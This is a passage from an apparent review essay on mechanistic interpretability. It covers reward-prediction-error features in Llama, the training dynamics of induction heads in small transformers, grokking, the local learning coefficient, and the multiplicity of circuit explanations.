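A reviewer suggested that Llama might just look up what it did in its best round so far. On the small grid, this look-up rule made nearly the same predictions as Llama. Demircan and colleagues therefore used a seven-by-seven grid with a random starting point in each round, so that copying an old route no longer worked. The look-up rule fell to about chance, but Llama still learned. This rules out the look-up rule, though not every method that uses past rewards without computing errors.

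### Later evidence

The same paper repeated most of its analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both had features that matched the errors, but neither played the fruit game as well as Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less well. The paper reports no experiments that removed features from Gemma or Qwen, and no other group appears to have repeated the ones on Llama.

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) found some attention heads in Qwen3-32B that attend more to earlier answers with high rewards, and others that attend more to those with low rewards. These heads track the reward itself. To show that they track a prediction error, an experiment would have to keep the actual reward the same and vary the reward predictable from the context.

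*Priors in Time* argues that standard sparse autoencoders implicitly treat the concepts in a text as independent from one moment to the next, although a language model's activity has a rich structure over time. A prediction error depends on everything that came before, so an autoencoder could split it over several features or blend it with something else. This might help explain why the match in the fruit game was only 0.58, but it wouldn't be a reason to discount the effects of removing the feature.

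### The error and the rate

All of this evidence concerns the prediction error, which changes from one moment to the next, and not the learning rate, α. Demircan and colleagues list α among the settings of their Q-learning program, at 0.1 for the two tasks with rewards and 0.05 for the word task. They didn't estimate it from Llama's choices or activity.

The correlations could not have revealed the learning rate either. Suppose one option gives a reward with a fixed probability, and two learners with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3 see the same outcomes. Their prediction errors have a correlation of 0.97, because most of the variation in the errors comes from the rewards. A feature that matches one learner's errors will therefore match the other's almost as well.

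Llama may not have a learning rate. It can use the whole prompt at every token, and it doesn't store a value that it revises after each round. It could compute an option's value by attending to past rewards with weights that shrink with age, as in Zhu and colleagues' sum. In that case α would describe how fast the weights shrink, and no component would multiply an error by α. If the weights shrank in some other pattern, a fitted α would only approximate that pattern.

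Researchers could test this by halving the error feature instead of removing it. If Llama updates its values by a fixed fraction of the error, this should have the same effect as halving α. A fit to the altered choices should then give half the original α and the same β, and the features that track values should change half as much after each reward. In the grid task, researchers could also vary the learning rate of the programs whose moves Llama reads, and check whether the value features change faster or slower to match.

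## Small transformers whose circuits are known

In a small transformer trained on artificial data, researchers can find the circuit and then work out what learning curve it should produce. Nobody can yet trace every step between a prompt and a choice in a model the size of Llama 3 70B. The curves in this section mostly plot loss or accuracy against training steps.

### Attention and the induction head

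An attention head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each earlier position. Each earlier position's score is the dot product of the query and that position's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

An induction head uses attention to continue a pattern. In the sequence A B C A B A, B followed both earlier occurrences of A, so the head predicts B. The vector for B at first contains nothing about the A before it, so the induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies each token's predecessor into the token's own vector. The induction head then attends to positions whose copied predecessor matches the current token, and copies the tokens at those positions to its output.

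*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form during a short window in training, which shows up as a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, show no bump.

### From a transformer to two numbers

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and a table giving the probability of every next state given the current one. They drew K tables at random and generated each training sequence from one of them.

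As in the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues, a network can either memorise the K tables and pick out the right one, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence. Either way, it can use how often each state occurs or which state follows which. After A B C A B A, frequencies make A the most likely next state, since it fills three of the six places, while pairs make B the most likely, since it followed both earlier As. When K was large, the networks predicted from frequencies for a long time, then switched abruptly to pairs by forming an induction head.

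To explain the switch, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network. The task treats all ten states alike, so they removed the feedforward blocks and every weight that would treat one state differently from another. Eight numbers remained, along with biases for the distance between positions. During training, most of the attention parameters stayed at zero, and two accounted for nearly everything that happened:

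first-layer score of the preceding position = δ (all others score 0)

second-layer score of a position = β × (share of its first-layer attention that fell on copies of the current state)

With 100 positions to choose from, the first layer puts 1 per cent of its attention on the preceding position when δ = 0, 60 per cent when δ = 5 and 99.6 per cent when δ = 10. Suppose δ is large and 10 of the 100 positions come just after a copy of the current state. The second layer then puts a total of 10 per cent of its attention on those positions when β = 0 and 94 per cent when β = 5. When δ and β are both large, the network averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, which is the best prediction available without knowing the table.

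### Plateau, cliff, plateau

Training starts with β and δ near zero, so both layers average over the whole sequence and the network predicts from frequencies. Raising only one of them hardly helps. If only β rises, each position still contains an average of everything before it instead of a copy of the previous token. If only δ rises, the second layer doesn't use the copies. To a first approximation, the loss depends only on the product βδ, which is tiny while both numbers are tiny, so the curve is almost flat at first.

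This approximation doesn't explain why β and δ become positive, since two negative numbers have the same product. Gibson and colleagues found two weak statistical effects that push them the right way. In a random chain, a state is slightly more likely than usual to come back two steps later, so attending to the preceding position helps a little even without the second layer. Also, the average over everything before a position contains slightly more copies of the states that tend to lead to it, which gives β something to work with before δ has grown. Near the plateau, the two numbers grow at the rates

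dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N)

dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N)

where N is the length of the sequence and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like the logarithm of N. I and F are positive constants set by the distribution of chains. With ten states and the settings used, F is about 0.08.

β and δ therefore grow steadily from the start of the plateau, while the loss barely moves. When they reach about 1, the exponentials in softmax dominate and the loss drops steeply. It levels off again when the induction head is complete.

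### Testing the two-number theory

Gibson and colleagues removed the first statistical effect by redrawing the second-to-last state of every sequence at random. The theory predicts that δ then grows only through its product with β. Since β grows in proportion to time t, δ should grow at a rate proportional to t, and hence as t². In the experiments, β still grew in proportion to t after this change, but δ grew as t² instead of t.

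The rates also imply that the induction head takes a time proportional to N/log N to form, where N is the sequence length. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 should therefore delay the drop by a factor of about 1.8. The scaling held in the reduced network and in a more ordinary two-layer transformer without the first feedforward block. But Gibson and colleagues report that more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory does not capture.

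With fewer than about 94 chains, the full transformer memorised them instead of forming an induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary to a race, in which the first circuit to become useful takes over and deprives the other of further training. Wurgaft and colleagues had explained a similar choice by a trade-off between loss and complexity. With 94 chains, some of 64 otherwise identical runs formed the head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, as expected in a close race. Slowing only how fast the first layer learned to attend to the preceding state roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the network each chain's identity as input, which speeds up memorising, raised the boundary about tenfold. The race account predicts the direction of both shifts but not their size.

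### Two kinds of parameter in one paper

β and δ meet the mapping requirement from the nerve-impulse debate by construction, because they are weights in the reduced network. A researcher can read them off at any step without looking at the loss. In the full transformer no single weight plays either part, so Gibson and colleagues measured the matching attention patterns, which rose as the induction head formed. There, β and δ are closer to effective parameters.

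Someone who had only the loss curve might fit a sigmoid to it and report the midpoint. That number would be a genuine fact about the run, but it would mix N, I, F, the learning rate and the position of the cliff. Doubling the learning rate would roughly halve the midpoint and leave the finished circuit the same. The plateau itself reveals little more. Under gradient descent, the loss there falls at a rate proportional to

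(I·H/(3N))² + (F/(3N))²

so a perfect measurement of the slope at one sequence length would give the sum of the two squares and neither push separately.

Gibson and colleagues also fitted an ordinary curve to the delay between generalising and memorising. When K is above 94 but not too large, the network generalises first, and the delay grows with K. The formula was an offset plus a term proportional to (K₂ − K)^(−γ), and the fit gave a K₂ of about 7,000 and a γ of about 2. K₂ is meant to be the number of chains above which the network never memorises. Extrapolating the share of chains that the networks had memorised gives a limit of about 5,000, which is some independent support for the fitted value. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the corresponding limit rose almost exponentially with the width of the vector that identifies the chain, and fell tenfold when the researchers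 removed one layer from the part that decodes this vector. So K₂ probably reflects a capacity of the network. The exponent γ has no such support and is best read as a summary of the delays.

### Holding one part still

A single drop in loss can hide much of what changes inside a network, as another experiment shows. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes two-layer transformers trained on short sequences. Each sequence contained two labelled characters from various alphabets and a third character to label. The networks soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence. Their accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

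Suppose that the circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, that it works when their product is 1, and that the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and similar equations for b and c. If all three start at 0.01, they hold one another back, and the plateau lasts about 100 units of time. Starting at 0.02 halves it. But if b and c are already 1, the equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a, and a rises along a plain exponential with no plateau at all. (Singh and colleagues used vectors in place of the three numbers.)

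They therefore fixed parts of the real circuit in their finished state from the start of training and trained the rest. With the first layer's work supplied, the drop took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly, like an exponential, when only copying the label to the output was left to learn, and its fall was close to exponential when only matching characters was left. These results point to three parts: copying the predecessor, matching, and copying the label.

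The three parts explain differences that the overall curve leaves ambiguous. Using more kinds of character delayed the drop, and so did using more labels, so a fitted midpoint would move later in both cases. Singh and colleagues looked at each part separately and found selective influence: more kinds of character slowed the matching part but not label copying, while more labels did the reverse.

### Grokking

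In grokking, a network learns its training examples quickly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 feedforward units. They trained it on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 at 113, so 50 + 80 = 17. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

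They worked out the algorithm from the finished weights. The network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every such term is largest when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, 16 and 18 would score almost as well as 17. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and each of its two neighbours scores about −2. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent.

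This made two internal measures possible. The restricted loss is computed using only the five frequencies, so it tracks how good the new circuit is. The excluded loss is computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it tracks how well the network could do from memory alone. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, when weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised answers. A sigmoid fitted to test accuracy would therefore put the new circuit's formation thousands of passes too late.

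Both measures use frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network, so nobody could have computed the measures in advance. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### The local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) used the local learning coefficient, which can be estimated without knowing the circuit. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², these settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, λ = 1/4, and a weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A lower coefficient thus means that the weights can vary more without making the network perform worse. The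 researchers estimated λ by sampling weight settings near the network's own and measuring the average rise in loss.

They took pauses in the coefficient's movement as the boundaries between stages of training. One of their two networks, a transformer with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt:

| End of stage (step) | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What else changed |
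|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
| 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs, and many scaling weights in its last layer fell towards zero |
| 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, with the collapse of weights reaching earlier layers |
| 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing significant found |

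The third and fourth stages are barely visible in the loss, which fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps, while the coefficient fell by more than 56. The other network was a language model with about three million weights and no feedforward blocks. It also went through five stages and formed its induction circuit during the third and fourth.

The coefficient describes the weights and their surroundings, and it could not have been obtained from a curve fitted to the loss. The network still does not use it in its computation. The theory strictly defines the coefficient only at a minimum, which a network still in training has not reached, although the estimates were stable. Hoogland and colleagues show that the stages coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, but leave open whether one causes the other.

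### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

Using a circuit to judge a fitted parameter is much easier if there is only one circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether there is only one, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

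They first deleted parts of the network in every possible way and kept each remainder that still computed XOR perfectly, which gave 85 circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label the units as logic gates that agreed with the units' activity. They found 45,543 valid labellings, an average of 536 per circuit.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. The usual standard is causal alignment, which requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network. Take the algorithm "(a or b), and not (a and b)". With inputs 0 and 0, it outputs 0. If we replace only its value for "a or b" with the value from inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 1. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network by running it on both pairs of inputs and copying the activity of the units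 that supposedly represent "a or b" from the second run into the first. The network passes this test if it also outputs 1. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps in which the algorithm and network agree.

XOR can be written as 56 formulas of the permitted depth. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them on this network, and both reached perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 placements. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit explanation. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, so an XOR network with more units than it needs may be an unusually bad case. But the final layers of a larger network,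 which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Larger models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, which suits an induction head. The circuits' connections differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated searches. Yet circuits found with rare tokens worked on common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99 per cent of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search procedure picks one of many equivalent versions of a single mechanism. That can't be assumed in general,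 because the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable in a similar check.

### Stricter tests or looser aims

Méloux and colleagues discuss two ways to respond, one of which is to make the tests harder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both reproduce the behaviour, and they are equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit does not select one. Only the circuit with both units also passes tests that intervene on single units. If the input is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0.

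Causal alignment also needs limits on how researchers may match a network's activity to an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, networks with random weights reached an interchange accuracy above 80 per cent because the matching was so flexible.

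Results also depend on the kind of intervention. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 chosen neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent. Setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect, so the chosen ones seemed to hold relevant knowledge. But replacing their values with those they had on other questions changed almost nothing. They carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign of question-specific information. The error feature in Llama should be checked in the same way, because Demircan and colleagues mainly tested it by setting it to zero.

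The other response is to accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, although the two posit different entities. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that interpretations can't be unique, since they depend on the chosen level of detail. But Méloux and colleagues had fixed the level of detail, so their rival explanations still conflict.

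The looser standard is adequate for a fitted parameter if the aim is to forecast or steer, but it is too weak to support the claim that the network holds a particular quantity in a particular place. An intermediate claim is sometimes possible. The network that Singh and colleagues studied reached 98 per cent accuracy with its strongest induction head alone, and also with all the other heads but not that one, so there is no good answer to which head does the matching. The heads' total attention to matching positions is still well defined, and a parameter like β could describe that total even if researchers disagree about the circuit.

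### Equal loss, different behaviour

Whole networks can also learn different circuits for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this happened with modular addition when the training settings changed, though it proposes one abstract algorithm that covers the different circuits.

Networks with the same loss can behave differently. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then tested whether it would still equalise the numbers of a's and b's when given prompts such as "abaa", which break the order and never occur in the data. It did so in 43.7 per cent of cases. Two other networks, which had extra training to encourage or discourage this, reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates. The loss does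 not measure this difference because it averages only over strings that occur in the data.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for in-context learning. A model can match another's predictions arbitrarily closely, on average over the training distribution, and still give the wrong answer after a long enough list of examples. Such prompts are so rare in the training data that failing on them adds almost nothing to the loss. Two models could therefore have nearly equal pretraining losses even if only one learns from its prompt, and we could not tell which from any parameter fitted to those losses.

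### From the curve back to the circuit

To justify interpreting a fitted parameter as a quantity inside the network, a researcher would have to locate that quantity, predict its value from the curve alone, change it, and show that the curve changes as the fit predicts. Gibson and colleagues did much of this, but they started from the circuit and derived the curve. The reduced network would be a good place to try starting from the curve, because β and δ are already located there.

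The researcher would record only the loss, at several sequence lengths. Multiplying the slope of each plateau by 9N² gives a number proportional to I²H² + F². A straight line through these numbers, plotted against H², has a slope proportional to I² and an intercept proportional to F², so separating the two constants takes more than one length. If the learning rate is known, the researcher can use the constants to predict how β and δ grow during the plateau, then check the predictions against the weights. The prediction for δ would be less precise, because δ's push is weaker than β's and adds little to the plateau's slope.

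The last two steps use the method of Singh and colleagues. Holding δ at a large value from the start should remove the plateau, since the loss would fall as soon as β began to grow. Holding δ at zero should prevent the sudden drop. Starting δ at small values between these gives a sharper test, because the fitted rates imply how much earlier the drop should come for each value. As a control, the researcher could hold fixed one of the parameters that stayed at zero anyway, which should not change the curve.
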